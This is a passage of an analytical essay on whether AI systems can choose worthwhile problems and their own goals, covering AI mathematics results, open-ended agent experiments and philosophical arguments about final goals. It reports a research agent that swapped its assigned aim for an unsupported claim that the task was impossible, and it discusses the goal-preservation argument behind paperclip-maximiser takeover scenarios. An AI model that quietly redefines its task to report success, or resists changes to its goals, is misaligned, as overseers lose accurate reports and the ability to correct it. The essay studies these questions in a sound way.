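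OpenAI denied Buckmaster and Alpöge's accusation that it had used their work, but this did not address the letter. Its closest statement on the broader issue came in August, before the letter appeared, when it published its ten results. It said that a technology company could not by itself answer questions about AI's role in mathematics, and it expressed respect for the concerns of the Leiden Declaration's signatories. That declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, says that credit for a result should belong to humans. OpenAI disagreed, at least for proofs that an AI system generates entirely, saying that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the result was produced. This is a serious disagreement about attribution, but it does not settle whether a problem's fame is a good reason for a company to choose it.

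Others have argued for solving problems in large numbers, including Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but he points out that mathematicians constantly use theorems they haven't fully understood. No one can absorb every detail of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages. Formally verified proofs by AI would give people more theorems to build on, and a true statement may be useful before anyone understands why it is true. Nguyen would also count it as a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for machines.

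His argument is most convincing for theorems that other people need. It is less convincing for the unit-distance problem, which mathematicians valued mainly for the ideas a solution would require. The first explicit exponent for that problem was so close to 1 that it is hard to think of a use for it. Nguyen also suggests that a large number of AI proofs might force mathematicians to confront the question of what is worth understanding, which leaves that judgement with people.

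In a second response on the same site, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts the distinction between understanding and results but criticises the medallists for neglecting their own institutions. He argues that universities judge researchers by their lists of papers, so it would be odd for mathematicians to blame machines for producing what they themselves reward. If he is right, a system that learned its priorities from hiring and publication records might learn to maximise the output that the profession rewards rather than what its members say they value.

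Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, raises a different objection. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and treat understanding as a means, others do the reverse, and many fall in between. He thinks this variety has been good for mathematics and worries that the letter tells a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their attitude is wrong.

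He does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes and wrote down the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6, or $3!$. He found that taking repeated differences of $n$th powers always leads to $n!$. He didn't prove the theorem, so a count of solved problems would leave this effort out, but he later understood difference sequences much better than he otherwise would have.

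There has been little time to test whether the medallists' fears about the effect on mathematics are justified. Hindustan Times compares them to old worries about ballpoint pens and calculators, which proved largely unfounded, but the comparison is weak because neither pens nor calculators could solve the problems that mathematicians trained on.

The Leiden Declaration raises a related worry about who decides what mathematicians study. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, from the IMA, a British professional body, summarises this worry as a risk that technical feasibility or commercial interests will shape research. FAR illustrates the risk from technical feasibility, because it could only recommend a result if it could answer the question.

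### Are Erdős problems a fair sample?

Much of the evidence about AI and open problems comes from questions posed by Erdős. They suit AI developers because a public catalogue lists them, many have short and precise statements, and volunteers have translated hundreds into Lean. Those features may also make them unrepresentative of open problems in general. Erdős asked mainly about combinatorics and number theory, and a newcomer can understand many of his questions without learning an elaborate theory. A single clever construction sometimes answers one, as in the unit-distance problem.

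The problems also vary greatly in how much attention they have received, so a success rate over the whole catalogue mixes famous problems with ones that few people have tried.

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) suggests that the wider evidence is also concentrated in combinatorics. It reviews papers that made substantive use of AI and finds 717 records of named open problems, of which 103 remain open and 93 are only partly solved. Combinatorics has by far the most records, followed by number theory, algebraic geometry and probability. But mathematicians in those fields also use AI more, so these counts don't show whether AI is better at combinatorics or is just used there more often. The named problems also aren't all long-standing, since 36 of the records concern problems first posed in 2026.

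The First Proof project provides a much smaller but broader sample. As Tao describes it, mathematicians from a wide range of fields contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. Experts refereed answers from four AI systems for correctness and quality of writing. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system, typically at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is good evidence that AI can solve research problems outside Erdős's favourite areas. However, these problems were probably easier than many open ones, since their contributors had already solved them.

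Neither sample tests whether AI can find a good question. Adamczewski and Bloom say this about FrontierMath Erdős, and quote Daniel Litt, who says that in his own research he looks for "the most basic situation in which our understanding fails". This search comes before there is a problem statement to catalogue.

### How could anyone test a system's taste?

Selecting problems from the literature, inventing a concept and judging importance as experts do are different achievements. FAR gives good evidence of problem selection, at least for finding questions that it can answer. Aggarwal and colleagues demonstrated concept invention in a limited way, with a known concept and carefully chosen ingredients. There is hardly any evidence that AI systems can judge importance as experts do. AM's partly successful ratings of its own concepts don't add much, because Lenat was the only judge.

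A direct test would have an AI system and several experts independently rank the same set of unsolved problems by importance. The problems would need to be new, because a language model could otherwise repeat what it has read about their reputations. The system's agreement with the experts would be judged against the experts' agreement with one another. If two experts agree 70% of the time about which of two problems matters more, a system that agrees with each of them 70% of the time does as well as they do. The result might depend heavily on which experts took part, given the variety of attitudes that Gowers describes.

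Scoring a system by its agreement with experts could still penalise it for seeing something they had missed. Aggarwal and colleagues quote the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's view that the decisive thing is often "to see the question that had not been seen". A panel might rank such a question low until someone showed what it led to. Testers could wait and count how often later papers use each answer, but that count would be another proxy for a problem's worth, and AI systems that write papers could inflate it.

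## What do AI agents do when the task is left open?

Researchers can test an AI system's sense of what is worth doing by asking it to rank other people's problems, or by leaving its own task open and watching what it does. They have tried the second approach with AI agents, in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, sometimes for days. Some agents had to work out the goal of a game, some had to produce good research on an assigned question, and some had no task at all.

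### Working out how to win

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of them private so that developers can't prepare for them (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). On each turn the agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and replies with an action, such as pressing one of a few keys or clicking a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The prompt includes the lines "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", but the agent has to work out what the keys do and what completes a level.

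The first level of each game is deliberately easy. In one game, an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 355 chance of completing it. Completing a level shows the agent an example of a winning state, and later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. The benchmark gives no other reward signal, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The paper's program keeps a map of the states it has visited and uses visual cues to decide what to try next. It did much better than the language models of the time, which suggests that an agent can make progress by searching systematically until it reaches a winning state.

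Scores depend on how efficiently the agent completes each level. If a good but representative human player takes $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent earns $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. An agent that completed only the first level of each such game, using four times as many actions as the person, would score $\tfrac1{16}\times\tfrac1{15}$, or about 0.4%.

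That is close to what the best models scored when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory, and the Standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a different harness that also preserved its reasoning between turns, Astra scored 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% on this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none. Much of Astra's remaining difficulty on the Standard harness therefore seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out.

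The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities that the benchmark tests, and defines it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions", partly through the agent's own "intrinsic drive". But the scores don't measure this, because a designer wrote each game's win condition before any agent played it. The goal is hidden rather than undetermined, and an agent that found some other state more interesting and stayed there would score nothing for doing so. The foundation's earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), called the ability "goal acquisition", which is a better name because the agent has to find a goal that already exists.

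To test goal-setting, the designers could remove the win condition and keep the rest of the game. Astra could presumably still learn the rules, but counting its actions would no longer produce a score, because there would be no agreed point to stop.

### Research on somebody else's question

AI companies now report how much of their own research AI systems do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI adds that "people still set our research priorities". The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. The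 26% is not the share of research questions that Claude chose, because a system can lead a project by deciding how to carry it out after somebody else has chosen its aim.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do after people choose the research question. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One concerned the structure of language models' personas and how far people can control them. The other concerned how to detect shifts in the data received by a type of model that works with tables.

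The papers' authors, who had spent months on the questions, wrote them up without hinting at promising approaches. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. It could not look up the authors' findings online. The authors graded the results as conference reviewers would.

Even with the questions given, the agent had to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would test them and judge when an answer was good enough. It handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

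Both reviewers found the agent's opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agent then abandoned most of them after small, weak tests. For the personas question, it planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. For the question about tables, it tried and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with most of the six days still left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

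In effect, the agent replaced the goal of building a detector with the goal of showing that nobody could build one. Researchers sometimes make that change for good reasons, but this agent's evidence was a handful of failed attempts. The experiment's design may also have encouraged the change, because the agent had to submit a paper and had no option to report that it had failed.

The agents had plenty of warning that their work was poor, because the AI reviewer they could send drafts to never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They usually responded by adding caveats or making smaller claims, and neither started again with a new approach. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, said the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

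Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. Sol found a dataset with real shifts, whereas the Claude agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It still made no original contribution, and it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI research will soon run away from human control. These biases probably didn't decide the grades, since the AI reviewer found many of the same faults. A more serious limitation is that the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and OpenAI has since released Astra. The study gives reasonable evidence that agents in mid-2026 were poor at judging which results were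 worth pursuing. The agents didn't have to choose their own questions, so the study doesn't show whether they would have chosen good ones.

Some systems have produced complete papers that passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention AI Scientist-v2, which had one of three manuscripts score above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. They caution against relying on such results because generating papers is cheap, so the announced successes may leave out many failures, as may announcements of solved mathematical problems. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

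### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, removed the task altogether. He tested six models, with three runs each, using a program that works in cycles:

1. The model receives a prompt that says "You have no external task and can do what you want".
2. It thinks, writes and uses its tools. It can store and search its own notes, and it can send a message to a human operator, who replies.
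3. It ends the cycle with a private note to itself.
4. The program immediately starts the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. A run lasts ten cycles.

The agents could only produce text because they couldn't browse the web or run code. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent set itself a project and worked on it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

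| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In one run, OpenAI's o3 model started without an assigned task and developed its own project. It first set itself the aim to "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration" and chose ant colonies as its subject. Ants mark good routes with pheromone, a chemical that attracts other ants, and programmers simulate this behavior to search for short paths. By the third cycle, the agent was studying how such algorithms fail. It then proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to repel the simulated ants from bad routes.

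The agent worked out a formula that divides a route's influence by $1+\tau^\gamma$, where $\tau$ is the amount of negative pheromone and $\gamma$ controls its strength. With $\gamma=2$, a route with $\tau=3$ would keep a tenth of its influence, while a route with no negative pheromone would keep all of it. In cycles 6 and 7, the agent analysed a toy example with two routes and decided that negative pheromone could act as a safety shield against hazardous actions. It then planned an experiment and wrote a simulation in Python, but had no way to run it. In the last cycle, it checked the code by hand, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

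This is a coherent project that nobody asked for. The agent formed subgoals, kept to one subject and checked its own work. However, Szeider calls the algorithm novel without describing any comparison with earlier research, and since the simulation never ran, nobody knows whether the idea helps. The run also doesn't show why the agent chose ants over any other subject.

In other runs, the agents turned to questions about themselves. An agent using Gemini tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle. It expected to message the operator but instead read its notes about itself. It called the mismatch a "fascinating result" and then predicted only the general type of its next action, which is much easier to get right. An agent using Claude Opus 4.1 began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after someone has replaced every plank. It applied the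 puzzle to its own identity, then moved on to theories of consciousness.

Szeider attributes such writing mainly to training on human text and does not treat it as evidence of self-awareness. He also asked each model to rate all 18 histories from 1 to 10 for signs of experience. Some histories received scores from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated them, so the ratings reflect the rater more than the agent.

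### How much came from the prompt?

Szeider's prompt gave the agents more direction than "do what you want" suggests. It describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructs it to choose what to explore. The o3 agent's opening aim repeated the words "continuous exploration". The prompt also says that the agent is autonomous, exists in cycles and has persistent memories. It offers hardly any subject matter besides the agent itself, so, unsurprisingly, 11 of the 18 agents made themselves the topic. The agents could barely choose to do nothing, because the program restarted each one as soon as it stopped.

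The operator may have influenced some runs too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. In the Opus run, the agent changed direction after the operator questioned a link it had drawn to Gödel's theorems. Later it asked about the "win condition" of their interaction, and the operator replied that the game could not be infinite because he was mortal. The agent spent the rest of the run on how an ending can give something meaning.

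But the operator's influence can't explain everything. The o3 agents sent an average of 0.7 messages per run, or about two in total across three runs, and every agent still found a project. The agents that wrote most about themselves also tended to ask the operator more questions, with Sonnet averaging 8.3 messages per run and Opus 7.7. The conversations may have encouraged their introspection, or models inclined to introspection may start more conversations.

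The prompt can't explain the differences between models either, because they all received the same one. Three of the six followed a single pattern in all their runs. If the patterns had been random draws with the same overall frequencies, three or more models would have done this only about 3% of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the categories come from the same runs they sort, and some cases were borderline, such as Grok's simulation of emotions with philosophical undertones. Szeider also kept the models' randomness settings low, which tends to make repeated runs more alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because Grok's setting was zero and it still produced all three patterns.

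The most natural interpretation is that training gives models default interests, which the prompt brings out. Szeider could test this by changing the wording. If a prompt that described a library instead of the agent's own cycles produced essays on history, the agents' focus on themselves would be due more to the prompt than to the model. Longer runs would also help, since ten cycles are too few to show whether an agent would move on from ants or keep returning to them. All six models have since been superseded, so their preferences are weak evidence about current models.

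None of the 18 agents asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent whose only tools are notes and messages has little opportunity to do otherwise.

### Agents that write their own tasks

Other experiments gave agents more tools. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent from a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and let it read and write files and run code. At the start of each run, the agent proposes its own task, taking into account its notes from earlier runs and anything the user has said. It then carries out the task and saves notes for later runs.

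The agent was good at completing these tasks but unimaginative in choosing them. Over a series of unsupervised runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs to test for square numbers. These exercises are common in the text used to train language models. The agent also repeated tasks when it failed to record that it had finished them. Telling it to store each task with its actions and outcome made its choice of tasks more varied.

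The agent that Nachkov and colleagues studied explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the next run improved, but the agent didn't save the request and the improvement soon disappeared. The researchers point out that the model had probably never been trained to propose tasks. Their observations are qualitative, and because they used a small model, their findings are a weak guide to what larger models would do.

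Ou (2026) describes an informal test of larger systems in his blog post *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*. He gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex a clean computer and told them to decide what to do, for 42 rounds each. Claude built Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Codex built a to-do list app. Ou restarted the experiment several times, and each system chose the same theme every time, though the programming language sometimes changed.

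This fits the idea of default interests, and a to-do app is as conventional as Nachkov and colleagues' calculators. But a computer with a terminal strongly suggests writing software, as Ou acknowledges. He also didn't control the randomness settings or compare different versions of the models. His test differs too much from Szeider's to count as a replication.

A small change to the instructions had a large effect on what Claude did. Without further guidance, it kept adding shallow features to its simulation. In another run, Ou told it to spend roughly 80% of its effort improving existing work and 20% exploring, and it went deeper into the mathematics of such grids and began to study versions in continuous space. Without specifying a goal, the guideline gave Claude part of a criterion for choosing what to work on, because it set how to weigh new ideas against old ones.

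Letting one agent set goals for others did not solve the problem. In an earlier version of Ou's system, a "strategist" agent proposed improvements to a piece of software, and other agents built, tested and documented them. After a week the agents were still working, but on changes such as renaming variables and adjusting the format of a log. The strategist never proposed rethinking the overall design.

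Agents may choose so narrowly because training rewards them for finishing tasks, not for finding out what else they could do. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Look Before You Leap* by asking agents to explore three simulated environments, including a household and a science laboratory. The agents had up to 100 steps and no task except to gather useful information. The researchers listed the important places, objects and possible actions in advance, then measured what share of them each agent discovered.

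Qwen3-4B, the model that Nachkov and colleagues used, found 28.5% on average, and 18.8% after further training that rewarded only task completion. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5%, so not all language models get stuck among a few familiar files. When another agent received Claude's notes before attempting a task, its success rate rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whereas notes from the original Qwen3-4B lowered it by 2.2.

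Training can also improve exploration. Ye and colleagues alternated between rewarding Qwen3-4B for completing tasks and rewarding it for discovering items on a list. The resulting agent succeeded at 77.2% of tasks, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone, and did better still when it could explore first. This reward is more targeted than one for novelty because the researchers had decided which discoveries mattered, but an agent in a new field of research would have no such list.

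## Can a machine choose its final goals?

The o3 agent in Szeider's experiment had no task when it began to study ant colonies. It is harder to say whether the agent chose a final goal, because that question combines three others.

| Question | In the ant-colony run |
|---|---|
| Does the system behave as if it sets its own goals? | Yes. It picked a subject, formed subgoals and kept to them. |
| Do its goals trace back to the people who built or prompted it? | At least partly. The prompt asked for exploration, and training probably made some subjects likelier than others. |
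| Does the system will its goals, in the sense of wanting to achieve them? | The record of its actions doesn't settle this. |

Observers can answer the question about behaviour by watching a system, but to answer the question about origins, they also need to know how people trained and prompted it. The question about the will depends on what a will is, which philosophers dispute. An argument that is sound for one of these questions may be irrelevant to the others.

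### The regress argument

A short argument suggests that no system can choose all of its goals:

1. To choose a goal rather than land on one at random, a system needs a criterion that ranks the candidates.
2. A criterion for ranking goals is itself a goal. A system that always picks the most interesting problem has the goal of pursuing what is interesting.
3. Either the system chose this criterion or it didn't.
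4. If it did, it needed a further criterion to choose by, and step 3 applies to that one too.
5. A finite system can't have made an endless series of choices.
6. So the series starts with a criterion that the system did not choose for a reason. Either something else supplied it or it is arbitrary.

This argument is about where a program's first criterion for choosing goals comes from. A program can keep setting itself new goals even if its designers supplied that criterion, as AM and Minimo did.

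Step 2 is the least precise, because a taste for short proofs can influence what a mathematician works on without being something she aims at. But the argument works just as well if it refers only to criteria. Another possible response is to let criteria support one another in a circle. A mathematician might value general theorems because they tend to have simpler proofs, and simple proofs because they are easier to generalise. This gives her a reason for each preference, but it doesn't explain why she started with this pair rather than another.

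I think the conclusion is correct but weaker than it sounds, because the first criterion can later be given up. Suppose a child believes she should do what her teachers say, and one of them tells her to question authority. She obeys, and after some years she no longer thinks obedience is a good reason for anything. She didn't choose her first criterion, but following it led her to give it up.

The argument applies equally to people. Infants don't choose their instincts or their upbringing, and everything they later choose builds on these. The philosopher Galen Strawson has used a similar regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for their own character. So anyone who concludes from the regress that machines can't choose their final goals must say the same about people.

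Nobody designed human instincts, whereas an AI company selects a system's training data and rewards for its own purposes and can retrain the system later. This difference matters for deciding who should answer for the system's goals, but an infant has no more choice about its first criterion for choosing goals than a machine does.

### Deliberating about ends

The regress argument assumes that a reasoned choice must appeal to a higher goal. Aristotle appears to support this when he says that people deliberate about means rather than ends. A doctor, for example, considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. Aurel Kolnai argued against this account of deliberation in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962). David Wiggins developed an alternative in the 1970s, starting from the observation that people often want something they can describe only vaguely, such as an interesting holiday. The hard part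 is working out what would count as one. A week of walking in the hills would be the holiday itself, rather than a means to it like a train ticket.

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson uses the term "specification" for making an end more specific. Roughly, he requires that achieving the more specific end also counts as achieving the original one, and that the added details are relevant to the original. People can judge a specification by how well it fits with their other ends and convictions, which may change in the process. They can do this even if the original end serves no further end.

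In the notation of planning, if $S_g$ contains the states that meet the original goal and $S_g'$ those that meet the specific one, the first requirement is that

$$S_g' \subseteq S_g.$$

A vague goal has no exact set $S_g$, so nobody can check this completely, but checking clear cases is often enough. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested argued that no detector can exist, which is not a way of building one, so it did not specify its goal.

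Suppose a user tells an AI system to "do good mathematics", and the system deliberates as follows.

| Goal | Reason for adopting it |
|---|---|
| Do good mathematics | The user asked for it |
| Prove as many new theorems as possible | A program can check the results |
| Explain results that surprised experts | Padded versions of $e=e$ would satisfy the previous goal, and they are clearly not good mathematics |
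| Explain why number systems of growing degree give more unit distances than Erdős's grid | Similar techniques have helped with another problem, so an explanation could be useful elsewhere |
| Find out which features of those number systems the construction needs, working only in the plane | Sawin found serious obstacles in three dimensions |

The second goal fails Richardson's requirement, because a system could achieve it without doing any good mathematics. The system notices this from an example, which it can recognise as bad before it can say in general what makes mathematics good. It then goes back to the original request and specifies it differently. The last goal is definite enough to plan for. The system could relax one condition on the number systems at a time and check whether the exponent stays above 1.

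Specification shows that a goal need not be either supplied or arbitrary. The user did not supply the final programme, since she never mentioned unit distances, and it wasn't arbitrary, because the system had reasons for rejecting the alternatives. A defender of the regress will correctly point out that the system needed a standard to recognise a bad theorem, and that this standard came from its training. Specification therefore doesn't show that a system can be the source of all its criteria.

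Specification has limits too. Another system could have started from the same request and reached a programme in a different field, and there may be no fact about which system did better. An agent also needs at least a vague end to start with, because specification only makes existing ends more specific.

### Designing without final goals

Herbert Simon questioned whether a planner needs a final goal. In later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he discusses plans that take generations to carry out, such as rebuilding a city. Nobody can foresee what people will want by the time such a plan is complete, and the planners' decisions mainly determine the conditions under which their successors will decide. Simon therefore suggests that what people call final goals are really criteria for choosing what to leave to those who come next. He compares this with oil painting, where each patch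 of colour changes the pattern on the canvas and the new pattern gives the painter new ideas about what to aim for.

On this view, one purpose of a goal is to get people to do things that will suggest further goals. Erdős's conjecture worked this way, since mathematicians now have new questions about number fields that they probably would not have asked without it.

Simon's proposal removes the fixed endpoint but keeps a selection criterion. He thought that very general preferences, such as for what is new or interesting, could guide a search, and programs like AM and novelty search have shown that this is possible. A system can therefore behave as if it sets its own goals without aiming at a final state. The regress argument still applies to the preference for novelty, which has to come from somewhere.

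### Would a rational agent keep its final goal?

Even if a system's first final goal came from its designers, it might later choose a different one. Several writers on AI risk have argued that a rational agent wouldn't. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument and attributes it to Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. It runs as follows:

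1. A rational agent judges every action by its current final goal.
2. Changing that goal is one of the actions it can consider.
3. After the change, the agent would no longer work towards the current goal, so it would achieve less of it.
4. The agent therefore judges the change to be a mistake and keeps the goal.

Suppose an agent's final goal is to make paper clips. If it keeps this goal, it expects to make 1,000 paper clips. If it switches to making staples, it expects to make 1,000 staples and only 10 paper clips. The agent refuses to switch because it judges both outcomes by its current goal, which counts only paper clips, though an agent that already cared about staples would approve of the change.

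The argument has exceptions. If somebody offers the agent 2,000 paper clips for adopting the new goal, accepting serves its current goal. A more careful conclusion is that a rational agent changes its final goal only when the change serves its current one. This is still a strong claim. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent AI that keeps its goal of making paper clips until it has converted the whole universe into them.

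People seem to be counterexamples, since a political activist may abandon her cause and devote herself to her family. According to Totschnig, defenders of the argument reply that evolution gave people an inconsistent mixture of instincts and social influences. On their view, the activist never had a single final goal to change. Totschnig finds this plausible in some cases but doubts it explains them all.

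His main objection is that the finality argument assumes an agent's goal is separate from its understanding of the world. The meaning of "make paper clips", for instance, depends on what the agent counts as a paper clip. He credits Steve Petersen with asking whether an object is still a paper clip once there is no paper left to hold and nobody left to use it. An agent that decides it isn't would have a reason to stop well before using up the universe.

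Technical language doesn't remove the problem. Physicists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so a goal stated in metres relies on a theory of light and time. If that theory proved confused, the agent would have to reinterpret the goal. People would face the same difficulty if they received an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning materials released. They could conclude that the instruction is impossible to follow, or try to work out what its author would have wanted if he had known modern chemistry. Bostrom himself recognises that a learning AI might go through crises of this kind.

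Totschnig counts such reinterpretation as full autonomy, because the agent determines for itself what its goal will be in practice. I think this overstates the agent's autonomy. Someone who asks what whoever wrote the phlogiston instruction would have wanted is trying to infer a hidden goal. She chooses for herself only where the instruction and the writer's intentions leave the answer open. Totschnig's objection does show that an agent's behaviour may change even if the wording of its goal stays fixed.

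He also raises an objection he considers incontrovertible. He argues that a general AI would understand what goals are, including that a goal has no authority unless some value supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or a subject's own will, but he expects the AI to change its original goal whichever view is correct.

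This objection can be disputed, because recognising that a goal lacks justification doesn't always make an agent give it up. Many smokers agree that they have no good reason to smoke. An AI could describe human values accurately and still make paper clips. If a value did lead it to stop, a defender of the finality argument could say that this value had been its real final goal. Totschnig needs the further premise that understanding a value gives an agent some motive to act on it, which philosophers have long disagreed about. His conclusion that a fully autonomous AI can't be ruled out is easier to accept than his prediction of what such an AI would do.

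### Does a capable system need a fixed goal?

The finality argument applies to agents that already have one final goal governing everything they do. In the 2022 post *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist asked why anyone should expect advanced AI to have this structure. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The post describes the structure as a "wrapper" around the system's skills. Playing chess, for example, has its own subgoal of winning, and a final goal such as "maximise paper clips" doesn't help decide where to move a knight. The wrapper only determines when to use each skill and for what purpose.

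nostalgebraist points out that people have very general skills but no such wrapper. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. The blogger accepts that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but says that this doesn't explain how training would produce such an agent.

According to one reply on the same page, goals may start out unstable and settle down as an agent becomes more capable. Its example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice and werewolf Alice want different things, and each undoes the other's work. Once human Alice is strong enough, she has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two might also agree on a compromise and turn themselves into a single agent that pursues it. In either case, Alice's goals become more consistent.

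Another commenter thinks that a learning system is more likely to have many values, with different weights in different situations. When it enters a field where these values give little guidance, it may look for a new value that fits the old ones. For example, a person with ordinary moral views might consider utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being, when deciding which charity to support. If utilitarianism conflicts with her belief that stealing is wrong, she can modify it, restrict it to questions about charity or reject it. This is close to Richardson's account of how people deliberate about ends, and the commenter expects something similar from AI systems.

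Both sides rely mostly on analogy. Current agents seem closer to nostalgebraist's description of people than to the wrapper, because a few sentences from an operator easily redirected the agents in Szeider's and Ou's experiments. But those agents had little power to change themselves, so the experiments don't test whether goals would stabilise in agents that could. Training also changes a system's goals without its approval, a point made about reinforcement learning in another reply to the post. The finality argument is only about what an agent would choose, so a system's goals might change repeatedly during training even if the argument is sound.

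### Whose goals are they?

Some sceptics accept that machines behave as if they have goals but say that these goals belong to people. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compares AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that people often describe as wanting to win, to a printer that keeps producing blank pages. Nobody thinks the printer has a drive to use up paper, and the column says that AlphaGo has no drive to win either. It calls such apparent acts of will "manifestations of will", meaning that they result from someone else's earlier will. The essay *Machine Intentions* describes a similar view, that a Mars rover's actions only extend the agency of its designers, though the essay itself calls for moderation on both sides.

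Saying that a goal "traces back to the designers" can mean that different decisions by the designers would have produced a different goal, or that the goal reflects something they intended. Both are true of AlphaGo, whose developers wanted a program that won. The faulty printer's behaviour depends on its programmers' decisions, but none of them intended it to print blank pages.

The o3 agent's interest in ants falls between these cases. It depended causally on training, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI intended anything about ants, and Szeider asked only for exploration. The choice of subject therefore extended a human plan only in a very general way, much as a student's essay topic extends the plan of a teacher who said "write about anything". Developers could measure the causal dependence by training copies of a model on slightly different data and comparing what the copies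 chose to do, which would tell them more about where the interest came from than asking the model why it liked ants.

### Landgrebe and Smith on the machine will

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the idea that a machine could have a will at all. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They simplify their argument as follows:

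1. Building it would require technology at least as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system, so nobody can emulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith compare this conclusion with the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. The complex systems they describe evolve, respond chaotically to small differences and have boundaries that change with the context. These systems are also "driven", which means that a reliable source of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium. Philosophy News reports that Landgrebe and Smith accuse the philosopher David Chalmers of overlooking the difference between living and non-living driven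 systems when he calls the brain a machine.

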